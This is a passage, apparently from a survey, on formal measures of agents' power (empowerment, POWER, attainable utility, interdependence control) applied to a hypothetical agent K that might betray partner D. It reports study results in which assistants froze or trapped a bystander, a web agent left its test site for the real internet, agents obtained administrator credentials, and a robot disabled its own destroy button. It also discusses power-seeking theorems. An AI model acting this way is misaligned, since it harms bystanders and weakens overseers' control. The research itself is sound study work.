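When several agents share a world, what K can bring about depends on how the others respond. Suppose K observes only whether D's goods arrive in the next round. If D supplies them whatever K does, K's actions don't affect what it observes, and it has 0 bits of empowerment over its supply. If D supplies them only when K has just cared for it, K's action determines whether they arrive, and K has 1 bit.

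Yet K is better off with the first D, which has no leverage over K. K also has 1 bit of empowerment if D delivers exactly when K orders it to. K's empowerment is therefore the same whether K commands D or D disciplines K.

The agents can also compete for empowerment. In some of the cases Salge and colleagues review, one agent can gain empowerment only at another's expense, while in others all the agents end up with high empowerment even though each seeks only its own. In one simulation, agents could sense only how many others were nearby in each direction. They gained empowerment by staying close enough to sense one another but far enough apart to move.

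An experimenter can also turn the measure around and ask how much empowerment D has while K is acting. If K shuts D in, so that D can reach one place instead of four, D falls from 2 bits to 0. Yang and colleagues build their definition of disempowerment on this idea. They add up an agent's empowerment at every step of an episode, giving later steps less weight, and call the total J. If π is the policy of the agent under study and π_ref is a reference policy for the same agent, then

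disempowerment of D = J_D(π_ref) − J_D(π),

and any positive value means that D has lost empowerment. The definition doesn't require knowledge of D's goals. It also registers a loss that a count of the places D visits would miss. If K carries D wherever K pleases, D may still visit all four places, but D's own actions no longer decide which.

### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues tested how often such losses occur as a side effect of helping a user. Their Disempower-Grid is a set of small grid worlds with walls, movable boxes and three agents. A user and a bystander each walk towards goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and an assistant learns to help the user. The assistant's reward does not refer to the bystander. Under the reference policy, the assistant acts at random, and the horizon is three steps.

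The study generated 100 five-by-five grid layouts for each of four levels of ability. In each layout, it trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers and serves the user's goal |
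|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The effect of giving the assistant more abilities depended on its objective. The two objectives produced similar rates of harm when the assistant could move only the boxes beside it, but very different rates once it could move any box. The largest gap appeared when the assistant could freeze the bystander. An assistant that served the user's inferred goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. In the formula for the user's empowerment, by contrast, the bystander already moves at random, which they think removed the incentive to freeze it.

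The bystander also lost out in ways other than freezing. Some assistants pushed boxes towards its goal, could not pull them back, and ended up standing on the goal themselves. Others built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it.

The percentages include any fall, however small, so noise in the estimates could produce a rate of about half even if the assistant had no systematic effect. The figures between 43% and 61% are therefore weak evidence of harm, while 96% is strong evidence.

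They also depend on the reference policy. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant learns to leave the box where it is. The bystander has lost empowerment compared with having a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box, but not compared with having no assistant at all. Similarly, a K that withdraws its care from D may be disempowering D compared with a K that cares for D, but not compared with a world without K.

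The estimation method moves everyone at random after the first step, so it captures the layout an assistant leaves behind better than what the assistant would do next. An assistant that follows the bystander around and blocks each move would score as less harmful than it is. For the same reason, an estimate for K that assumes D moves at random would leave out any power K gets from D reliably giving in to threats.

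In a further test on 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less. An experimenter could use this objective, or Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper, to build a K whose objective gives D's options a chosen weight.

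### Estimating empowerment from text

Counting works in a grid world, where an experimenter can list the states. Language model agents observe the world as text, and the same situation may be worded in hundreds of ways. A program that counts each wording as a separate state gets the probabilities badly wrong.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces EELMA, a method for estimating effective empowerment from recorded runs. EELMA takes the text an agent saw, the action it took and a text it saw some steps later. A pretrained language model turns each of these into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning. Small networks then learn to pick out the true later text from among later texts from other runs, once with the action as an input and once without it. The estimate of effective empowerment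 is the average difference between the scores with and without the action, which is larger when the action carries more information about the future.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also compute empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 with the directly computed values. When the team randomly reworded the observations in the grid world, direct counting was off by 0.30 bits on average and EELMA by 0.05 bits.

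Effective empowerment was also higher in more skilled agents. When agents could not reason step by step before acting, it fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle, although the same actions were open to them. Skilled agents scored higher even though capable agents are predictable, because Song and colleagues gave the agents a different random goal in each run. A skilled agent's actions therefore varied with its goals, and each action had a definite result. An experiment where K pursues one fixed goal throughout would lack that variety.

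They then used WebArena, which tests agents on tasks on realistic websites. In three of its four domains, a model's estimated empowerment rose with its reward, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.94, though each correlation compares only four models. The fourth domain, online shopping, showed no clear relation, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. With all the domains combined, the correlation was only 0.39, but this was still higher than for simpler measures, such as the variety of pages an agent visited.

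The failures show how an agent can have high empowerment and achieve little. On the Reddit tasks, one model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs. It could reach many pages there, but none helped with its task. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. Their estimated empowerment was high because their actions determined what they saw next.

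The method did identify a moment when an agent gained power. Song and colleagues changed one website so that an agent had to find a username and password before it could use the administrator's pages. One model managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure also gives a rough idea of the estimation error. An experimenter could use the same approach to find the steps at which K acquires new abilities without listing them in advance.

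Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture an agent's indirect influence on what other agents believe, decide and do. They also note that in a salary negotiation one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. At the end of path C, K similarly has one good alternative to D but hardly any more options than it had at the start.

### The choice of horizon

Every measure described so far requires choosing how far ahead to look (the horizon), and the results can depend heavily on this choice. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of helper either blocked the leader or stayed out of the way, depending on the horizon. An earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, was even less consistent in the same grid worlds. Its helper opened the door with a horizon of 3 steps but not with 1 or 12, and blocked the dead end with 3 and 12 but not with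 1.

A horizon can be too long. Salge and colleagues point out that with 100 steps, an agent can get from any square of their maze to any other, so every square has the same empowerment. Getting a horse would raise K's five-step empowerment but might not change its 100-step empowerment. Long horizons also require a lot of computation, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten.

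*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) objects that any fixed horizon is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent values later rewards. In one of the paper's examples, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles on a value as the horizon grows. The same happens with a ferry that links a harbour to four islands but doesn't run between the islands. If K starts at the harbour, it can be on any of the four islands after an odd number of crossings, which gives 2 bits of empowerment, but it must be back at the harbour after an even number, which gives 0.

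Their second objection is that empowerment leaves out control along the way. Suppose K chooses between two places to eat and later sleeps at one of two inns. In one world, each eating place leads to a different inn, so choosing where to eat also decides where K sleeps. In another, K can reach either inn from either eating place. In both worlds K can reach two places at each stage, so its empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon. But in the second world K can have both the meal and the bed it prefers, while in the first it may have to give up one to get the other.

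Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this by measuring the information K's actions carry about the whole path of states instead of the last state alone. The first of these worlds allows two paths and the second allows four, so K would have 1 bit in the first and 2 bits in the second. But this fix brings back a difficulty that Salge and colleagues describe. If an agent can perceive every action it has taken, then every sequence of actions has a distinct result, and the agent has the same empowerment everywhere. A measure based on whole paths comes close to having this problem wherever nearly every action produces a different path.

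Song and colleagues deal with the first objection differently. They draw the horizon at random, so that a horizon of k steps has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the average horizon is nine steps. Weighted this way, K's empowerment on the ferry is 0.95 bits if K starts in the harbour and 0.85 if it starts on an island. An experimenter who knows how much K values later rounds can set γ equal to K's own δ, which makes the measure's horizon about as long as K's. The measure still covers only one future moment at a time, so it does not count combinations of meals and inns.

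None of these repairs reveals the growth on path C, because a higher w makes K's situation without D more valuable to K but barely changes the number of things K can do. Turner and colleagues prefer their own measure, POWER, which replaces the count of states with the best value an agent can expect from them, averaged over many possible goals.

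## Power as the ability to serve many possible goals

POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word, measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals it might have. Each goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the world. To compute POWER, an experimenter picks many goals at random, finds the best policy for each, and averages the rewards those policies would earn.

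### The formula and the simplest case

Turner and colleagues define the measure as

POWER(s) = (1 − δ)/δ × average over goals R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards under the best policy for goal R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The remaining rewards have weights δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which add up to δ/(1 − δ), so multiplying by (1 − δ)/δ turns the sum into a weighted average of the reward per step. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as δ approached 1.

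POWER is thus an amount of reward per step, and if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER. Suppose K can go to any of n places in one step and stay there for good, and the reward for each place is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Whatever the goal, K does best to go to the place with the highest reward and stay, so its POWER is the expected highest of n draws. All n draws fall below x with probability xⁿ, so the highest exceeds x with probability 1 − xⁿ. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives

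POWER = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

If K can never leave one place, its POWER is 1/2, the average reward of a place. Being able to reach a second place raises it to 2/3. On path A, K's POWER rises from 0.80 (4/5) to 0.985 (64/65), while its empowerment triples from 2 bits to 6. The 64th place adds only 0.0002 because the expected reward of the best of 63 places is already close to the maximum. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can never exceed the expected reward of the best state in the world. An agent reaches this maximum if it can reach every state in one step and stay there.

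POWER also gives sensible results in the two examples where empowerment did not. In the example of the ferry between a harbour and four islands, K's POWER at δ = 0.9 is 0.66 in the harbour and 0.64 on an island, and we don't have to choose a horizon. In the example of the meals and the inns, if K gives meals and inns equal weight, it can expect an average reward of 0.67 when it can combine them freely and 0.62 when each eating place leads to only one inn.

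### Which goals to average over

The 0.985 figure depends on assuming that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Other assumptions give very different results on the same path.

| What K's possible goals reward | POWER with 4 places | POWER with 64 places |
|---|---|---|
| Each place has a random reward between 0 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.985 |
| Each place has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
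| Each place has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0 | 0.9999 | 1.00 |
| Only the farm is worth 1, and K can reach it from the start | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Path A multiplies K's POWER by twelve if few places would satisfy K, but adds practically nothing if almost any place would. Turner and colleagues give an extreme example in which every goal in the set rewards being shut down, so the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER.

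An experimenter who knows K's real goal could give it all the weight. POWER is then the value per round of K's best policy for its own payoff. Suppose δ is 0.9 and D withdraws permanently after a betrayal. K gets 3 a round if it keeps cooperating, and the equivalent of 0.4 + 0.9w if it betrays D at once. On path C, K's POWER therefore stays at 3 until w reaches 2.89, the breakdown point, then rises to 3.28 by the end of the path. No average over random places to be would reveal this point. But the experimenter needs K's payoffs, its δ and D's response to compute POWER this way, and could find the breakdown point directly from those. POWER is also constant before the breakdown point, so it doesn't show that K is getting closer to it.

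Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can ensure that an agent with unknown goals is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of any two. He assumes only that the agent has some preferences, that no outcome is favoured in advance and that no set of goals is ruled out. Ranking all situations by power therefore requires further assumptions about the agent's goals.

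His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first situation, K can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, K can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible. If nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, such an agent prefers the first situation, where it can rule out the bad outcome and guarantee itself 1 instead of an expected 0.92. For a "hard to please" agent, one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. It prefers the second situation, where it can make the good outcome more likely and expect 0.25 instead of 0.11.

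Tarsney's result still allows comparisons where one set of options contains the other. The 64 places at the end of path A include the original 4, and path B adds an action without removing any, so on either path K can do at least as well as before, whatever its goal. This assumes that D behaves as it did before. If D fled from K's weapon, K could end up worse off. Whether K is more powerful with 64 places and no weapon or with 4 places and a weapon, however, depends on what K wants. An experimenter can therefore use POWER more safely to track growth of one kind than to compare growth of different kinds.

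The problem also shrinks for very powerful agents, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be well placed to pursue practically any goal. Tarsney thinks that arguments about power are best at predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of reaching this level, and may be of little use for agents in a world with many strong rivals. Most simulated societies are closer to a world with many strong rivals.

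### What the power-seeking theorems establish

Turner and colleagues developed POWER to study whether agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power. They use symmetries in the world so that their result doesn't depend on one distribution of goals. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) illustrates the result with an agent that must either enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of two places or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that the agent must leave one of the places immediately after each visit and return to the other.

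With uniform random rewards, POWER is 0.67 in the right-hand room and 0.50 after shutdown. In the left-hand room, it is 0.59 at δ = 0.9 if the agent is in the place where it can stay. Other distributions of goals can reverse this order. But the right-hand room contains a copy of every option in the left-hand room, under different labels, so any goal that favours the left has a matching goal, with the rewards of the two rooms swapped, that favours the right. Turner and colleagues prove that entering the room with more options and avoiding shutdown each tend to be optimal for most goals in this sense.

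Thorstad objects that this doesn't show that artificial agents will take power from people. An agent may not pursue power even when it would be useful for the agent's goals, because agents have several goals and must weigh them against each other. He could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. An agent that does pursue some power need not pursue enough to disempower everyone else.

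He also argues that even if the theorems show that many possible reward functions would be dangerous, they don't show which ones designers will choose. He further objects that the modelled agents have little moral understanding or motivation, although they are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity.

These objections don't count against using POWER to describe what K could achieve, because in a test of K's motives the experimenter gives K its power and K doesn't have to seek it. But they do count against treating high POWER as evidence that K will betray D. The calculation replaces K's real goal with random ones, so K's POWER is the same whether or not it cares about D.

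### Attainable utility

Attainable utility is how well an agent could do at a particular goal if it pursued that goal from now on. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) uses it to limit the damage an agent does when its designers leave something out of its reward. A factory robot might break expensive equipment because nobody thought to penalise this, and correcting the reward afterwards won't repair the equipment.

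Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, rewards the agent for its task but penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other, auxiliary goals. With doing nothing as the point of comparison, the penalty for an action a is

penalty(a) = average over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|,

where Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could achieve for goal i after taking action a. Many goals are harder to achieve with broken equipment, so breaking it brings a penalty even if no goal on the list mentions it. Turner found that the method produced cautious but effective behaviour in small grid worlds even when the auxiliary goals were random. He then extended it to more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules, without a loss of performance on the task.

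The absolute value bars in the formula count gains as much as losses, so the agent is also penalized for acquiring abilities that its task doesn't require. They also prevent gains for some goals from cancelling losses for others. Suppose K closes one of the four places D can reach and opens a new one. D's POWER stays at 0.80, but the average absolute change is 0.067 because D has lost the best place for some of its possible goals and gained a better one for others.

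An experimenter can turn the penalty into a measurement by keeping the comparison and dropping the reward. At each of K's moves, the experimenter runs the simulation forward once with K's chosen action and once with K idle, then works out how well K could pursue each auxiliary goal in both versions. The average difference, with its sign, is the power K gained or lost by acting. The experimenter can do the same for goals that D might have, to measure how K's action changed D's ability to pursue them.

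As with disempowerment, the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an idle K, the measure shows a loss when K destroys D's shelter but not when K stops caring for D. To detect this second betrayal, the experimenter has to compare K's action with its earlier policy of caring for D.

### POWER in games with several players

With several agents in the world, K's best policy for a goal depends on what the others do. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos handles this by holding the others' policies fixed. The setting is a Bayesian game, in which each player privately learns its type, which determines its rewards, and then all players act at once. A player's POWER is the reward it can expect, averaged over its possible types, if it chooses the best action for each type while the others follow their fixed policies. In one example, a member of a project team has the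 most POWER if the others carry out every request and the least if they sabotage the work.

His main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, so one player can gain only if another loses. Suppose K hides food worth 1 in either a barn or a mill, and D searches one of them. D gets the food if it finds it; otherwise K keeps it. If K always uses the barn and D always searches there, D could get the food by continuing to search the barn, and K could keep it by switching to the mill. Each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, although the food is worth only 1. If both choose at random with equal chances, neither can expect more than 1/2 whatever it does, and the total is 1.

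Stavrianos proves that in any constant-sum game, total POWER is at least the constant sum, and equals it only when the players are in equilibrium. Away from equilibrium, at least one player could do better by changing its policy, and the missed gain adds to the total. He concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as players become more skilled. When a player improves, its own POWER stays the same, because POWER is calculated as if the player already played as well as possible. The other players lose POWER because they have fewer mistakes to exploit. If K learned to play better, D's POWER could fall while K's stayed the same.

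This scarcity doesn't carry over directly to K and D, because their game is not constant-sum. Their payoffs add up to 5 when both cooperate and to 0 when both refuse. Tarsney uses the example of friends ordering a pizza together to show how several agents can hold power at once. If each friend would go along with whatever another suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when they want different things and won't give way.

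K had more empowerment with a D that disciplines it than with an obedient D, although K is better off with the obedient one. Whether POWER has the same flaw depends on which goals K might have. If K's only goal is its own payoff and w = 0, POWER avoids the flaw, because K can get 4 a round from the obedient D and only 3 from a D that withdraws permanently after a betrayal. But if K's possible goals put random values on whether the goods arrive, POWER has the flaw, because K's POWER is 1/2 with the obedient D and 2/3 with the D that withdraws.

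### A fast learner and a slow one

Stavrianos's games last one round. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured POWER for two agents that move around a grid for many steps. Agent H stands for a human, and agent A for a powerful AI that learns much faster. Letting both learn at once would have raised the question of which equilibrium they would reach, since there may be several. The researchers avoided this by training the agents in turn:

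1. They drew random goals for H and trained it on each one while A moved at random.
2. They froze H's policies and trained A on its own random goals against each of them.
3. For every combination of positions, they calculated how much reward each agent could expect on average under these policies, normalised as in the formula for POWER.

H's score is therefore not its best possible value. It shows how well H does with habits it learned before A became capable.

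On an open three-by-three grid, when the two agents had unrelated goals, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, with a correlation of about −0.5 across the 81 combinations of positions. When the agents had identical goals, the correlation was 1. The negative correlation disappeared when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

Harris and simonsdsuo then used a maze with 31 cells and 961 combinations of positions, again giving the agents unrelated goals. They tested short-sighted and far-sighted agents, with and without a rule against occupying the same cell. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER in each case.

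| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| δ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation stayed negative in the larger world, though its size depended on the agents' patience and on whether they could block each other. The rule against sharing a cell reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because each lost options by standing next to the other and both did better apart. The same rule made the conflict worse when the agents were far-sighted, because A's POWER was highest where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor, and H's POWER was much lower there.

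This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the researchers raised the discount factor above about 0.9, though the maze and the available moves stayed the same. In a social simulation, K's POWER could likewise jump because the experimenter made K more patient, even though K gained no new ability.

The conflict between agents that could share a cell comes largely from how the experiment defines goals. Each agent's reward depends on where both agents are, so H faces a new set of rewards every time A moves. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position and neither could block the other, A's movements would make no difference to H. The corridor is better evidence of a real conflict because A can physically confine H there. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as examples, not a systematic study. They drew all rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, and note that real rewards are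 sparser. They also found that the policy A followed while H was learning affected the results fairly strongly.

Their procedure would not work for finding the level of power at which K stops cooperating for advantage. H learns alongside an agent that moves at random, and H's policy is then fixed, so H has no chance to learn to withdraw its help after a betrayal. If D were trained this way, it would have little leverage. An experimenter could keep the measure but would have to program D to withdraw its help, or let D continue learning once K is capable.

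### Counting the goals an agent can reach

Other researchers have built a measure that combines goals with bits. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that a robot should try to increase human power without guessing what any human wants. They treat a goal as a set of states that a person might like to reach, and define the person's power as

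power(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals g, and V(s, g) is the probability that the person reaches g from state s when trying to. If a person can reach any of k goals for certain and no others, the sum is k and the power is log₂ k bits. For a K that never makes mistakes, path A again goes from 2 bits to 6.

The exponent ζ (zeta), which Heitzig and Potham set to 2, gives more weight to reliable control. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Suppose instead that the person can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two different goals as its possible results. The person can then reach any one of four goals with a 50% chance by choosing the right toss. With ζ = 1, the sum would be 4 × 1/2 = 2, which also gives 1 bit. With ζ = 2, it is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which gives 0 bits.

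V is the probability of success for a person with limited knowledge and imperfect judgement, so extra options can reduce power. Suppose K is one-twentieth as likely to go to each of the other places by mistake as to the place it intends. With 4 places, K reaches the intended one 87% of the time and has 1.6 bits of power. Its power peaks at 2.4 bits with about 19 places. With 64 places, it succeeds only 24% of the time and its power falls to 1.9 bits. On path A, this measure would first rise and then fall, while K's option count kept growing.

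Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door separated a human from part of the grid. The robot was rewarded only for human power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help, though the test covered only one simple world. Like the helper that Franzmeyer and colleagues trained, a K with this objective could serve as a control in a test of motives.

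Heitzig and Potham chose parts of their 2025 formula for convenience. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead derives its rule for combining goals from a list of requirements. Unreachable goals must not count, and the names of the goals must not matter. These requirements, together with some technical conditions, force the measure to be a function of a sum with one term per goal. A preference for reliable control makes each term grow faster than the probability of success. If an equal delay to every goal must leave comparisons unchanged, each term must be a power of V with an exponent above 1. Finally, power over two unrelated worlds must add up. With 4 options in one world and 16 in the other, a person has 64 combinations and should have 2 + 4 = 6 bits, which requires a logarithm.

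The later version also discounts distant goals. At a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that a person is certain to reach in two steps has V = 0.81. The experimenter still has to make the remaining choices, such as the discount factor, the exponent and the set of possible goals, so Tarsney's result still applies to the derivation.

Heitzig and Potham add up the power of individuals in a group in a way that protects those with the least. At one setting of their formula, no gain to three other people who each have 1 bit can make up for taking a person's last bit. This could be useful in simulations where K has several dependents, because an ordinary average could rise while one of them lost every option. The 2026 paper contains no experiments and doesn't examine how one human affects another's power.

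Both versions calculate a person's chances under the robot's actual policy. If D can reach four goals with K's help and only one without it, D has 2 bits while K helps and 0 bits if K stops. D's measured power therefore depends on K continuing to help, and it can rise while D becomes more dependent on K. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot usually lets a human pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end its help to the human. To discourage dependence, they suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start to act at random, or even to minimise human power. An experimenter could also calculate D's power twice, once with K helping and once with K reducing D's power as much as it can.

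## Control over what happens to others

Destroying D's shelter and painting a fence each add one bit to K's empowerment. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to look at D, and can measure how much K changes either what D does or what D receives.

### Changing what another agent does

Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, turned his definition of power, getting B to do something B would not otherwise do, into a number. If w is something A can do and x is a response by B, then

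M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w).

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, whether or not his professor politely asks him to, so asking gives the professor no power. If a threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99%, M, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.98. M can also be negative. It is −1 for a father whose son always goes swimming when asked to stay home and mow the lawn, but would otherwise have stayed home.

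Dahl adds that A's act must come before B's response. Officials may carry out every policy a company president announces, but if the head of sales proposed each one beforehand, the president has less power than it seems. Similarly, if K cares for D only after D has supplied goods, a record of their dealings may show that the two acts occur together but not who influences whom.

Suppose D supplies goods with probability 0.9 after K has cared for it and 0.1 after K hasn't. K's power over D's supply is then 0.8.

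Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded learning agents for a similar kind of influence. At each step, an agent works out how another agent would have responded to each action it could have taken. It averages these responses, giving more weight to the actions it was more likely to take, and compares the average with the response to its actual action. For K and D,

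influence = Σ p(d | k) log₂ [p(d | k) / p(d)],

where k is K's action, p(d) is the average probability of D's action d, and the sum runs over D's possible actions. If K cares for D half the time, each of K's two actions scores 0.53 bits. If K cares for D 90% of the time, caring scores only 0.04 bits and withholding care scores 1.79, because D's response to the rare action is so unusual.

Averaged over many rounds, the influence score is the mutual information between the two agents' actions. It falls from 0.53 to 0.21 bits as K becomes more reliable, while Dahl's M stays at 0.8. Like effective empowerment, it depends partly on K's habits.

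Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games where agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. Agents trained with it earned significantly more as a group than standard agents, and more than agents that could see the others' actions but received no reward for influence. In one game, an influential agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view.

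This influence helped the agents that responded to it, but Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent might also influence others in uncooperative ways. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise notes that the reward favours influence whether or not anyone benefits.

Influence over another agent's behaviour and control over its payoffs can also each occur without the other. If D always walks on whichever side of the road K leaves free, K can have a full bit of influence over D's behaviour without lowering D's payoff. If K destroys D's shelter and D carries on as before, K has lowered D's payoff by 7 without influencing D's behaviour. A test of whether K treats D well needs a measure based on D's payoffs.

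### Splitting a payoff table into three kinds of control

Interdependence theory, which the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley developed, divides the variation in each person's payoff into three parts. Own control depends on that person's choice, partner control (which Thibaut and Kelley called "fate control") depends on the other's choice, and joint control depends on how the two choices combine. To calculate each part, the experimenter averages the person's payoffs in half the cells of the payoff table and subtracts the average of the other half.

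The next table does this for K and D, giving every cell equal weight.

| Cells averaged | K's payoff | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| K cares for D | (3 + w − 1)/2 = 1 + w/2 | (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 |
| K does not care for D | (4 + w)/2 = 2 + w/2 | (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5 |
| D supplies goods | (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 | (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 |
| D does not supply | (w − 1 + w)/2 = w − 0.5 | (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 |
| Both help, or neither does | (3 + w)/2 | (2 + 0)/2 = 1 |
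| Only one helps | (4 + w − 1)/2 = (3 + w)/2 | (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 |

K's control over D is the difference between D's first two averages, 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3. D's control over K is 3.5 − (w − 0.5) = 4 − w, which equals D's leverage. Each agent's own control is 1, the amount it loses by helping, and joint control is 0 for both because the last two rows are equal.

On path C, K's control over D stays at 3 and only D's control over K falls. *The Dynamic Reactance Interaction* explains that, in interdependence theory, the less dependent person has more power. By that standard, D is slightly more powerful than K at the start, and K becomes more powerful than D when w passes 1.

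Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, programmed this procedure into a simulated robot. In their example, a robot and a human respond to a toxic spill where the victims need cleaning before anyone can rescue them, so the two achieve nothing unless they choose the same job. If each gets 4 when they choose the same job and 0 otherwise, neither can change the other's average payoff by switching jobs, so partner control is 0 and joint control is 4. But a robot that sees the human's choice first can reduce the human's payoff from 4 to 0 by choosing the other job. In a game with joint control, partner control can therefore understate the harm K can do when K knows D's move.

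Wagner and Arkin also use an index of dependence from Kelley and Thibaut:

dependence = (partner² + joint²)/(own² + partner² + joint²).

The dependence index runs from 0, for someone whose payoff depends only on their own choice, to 1, for someone with no control over their own payoff. On path C, K's index falls from 0.94 to 0.39, while D's stays at 0.90. Multiplying all of D's payoffs by ten would not change D's index, even though K could then do D ten times as much harm, so the index can't replace a measure of the amount of control.

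### An experiment that varied both kinds of control

*Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) used this arithmetic to design games for 398 students. Each student chose once whether to cooperate or compete, believing they were playing either alone against another person or as part of a group against another group. Competing always earned more than cooperating. The table gives each position's control, in credits, and the share of students who competed.

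| Position | Control over own payoff | Control over partner | Partner's control over player | Individuals competing | Groups competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 20 | 40 | 40 | 43% | 69% |
| Strong, unequal control over the other | 20 | 40 | 20 | 84% | 87% |
| Weak, unequal control over the other | 20 | 20 | 40 | 65% | 68% |
| Strong, unequal control over own payoff | 40 | 40 | 40 | 74% | 75% |
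| Weak, unequal control over own payoff | 20 | 40 | 40 | 54% | 74% |

Across both unequal games, 80% of strong players competed, compared with 65% of weak ones. The kind of power made no significant difference. Wildschut and Insko link the strong players' behaviour to a greater wish to win. But strong players never had more control over their partners than players in the equal game. In one unequal game, their partners had less control over them, and in the other, strong players gained more by competing.

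In both strong positions, mutual cooperation also paid the player the same as mutual competition, whereas in the other three positions it paid 20 more. The experiment therefore shows that people compete more when they have less to gain from their partner's cooperation. It doesn't show whether they would compete more if the only change were that they could harm their partner more, as on path B.

Wildschut and Insko describe two earlier experiments in which the strong side had one-way control. In one, a group could confiscate the paper figures that two other groups had folded to earn money. The group with this power earned more than the other two, and the researchers described its treatment of them as remarkably callous. But because the other groups could not do the same to it, this experiment also combined high control over others with low dependence on them.

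### The worst a partner could do next

Interdependence theory works on small payoff tables. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, devised a measure for worlds with many steps. They define the power of agent j over agent i as the amount i would lose if j took the worst possible action for i in the current step, instead of its usual one, and then went back to its usual policy. In symbols,

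power of j over i = Vᵢ(usual action) − min over j's actions a of Vᵢ(a),

where Vᵢ is i's reward in this step plus the discounted rewards i can expect afterwards. Li and Dennis call this 1-step adversarial power. It counts only losses that j could have avoided causing. If every action open to j costs i 10, j has no power over i.

They illustrate it with a two-player game in which each player chooses X, Y or Z. The table shows one player's payoff.

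| This player's choice | Other plays X | Other plays Y | Other plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 |
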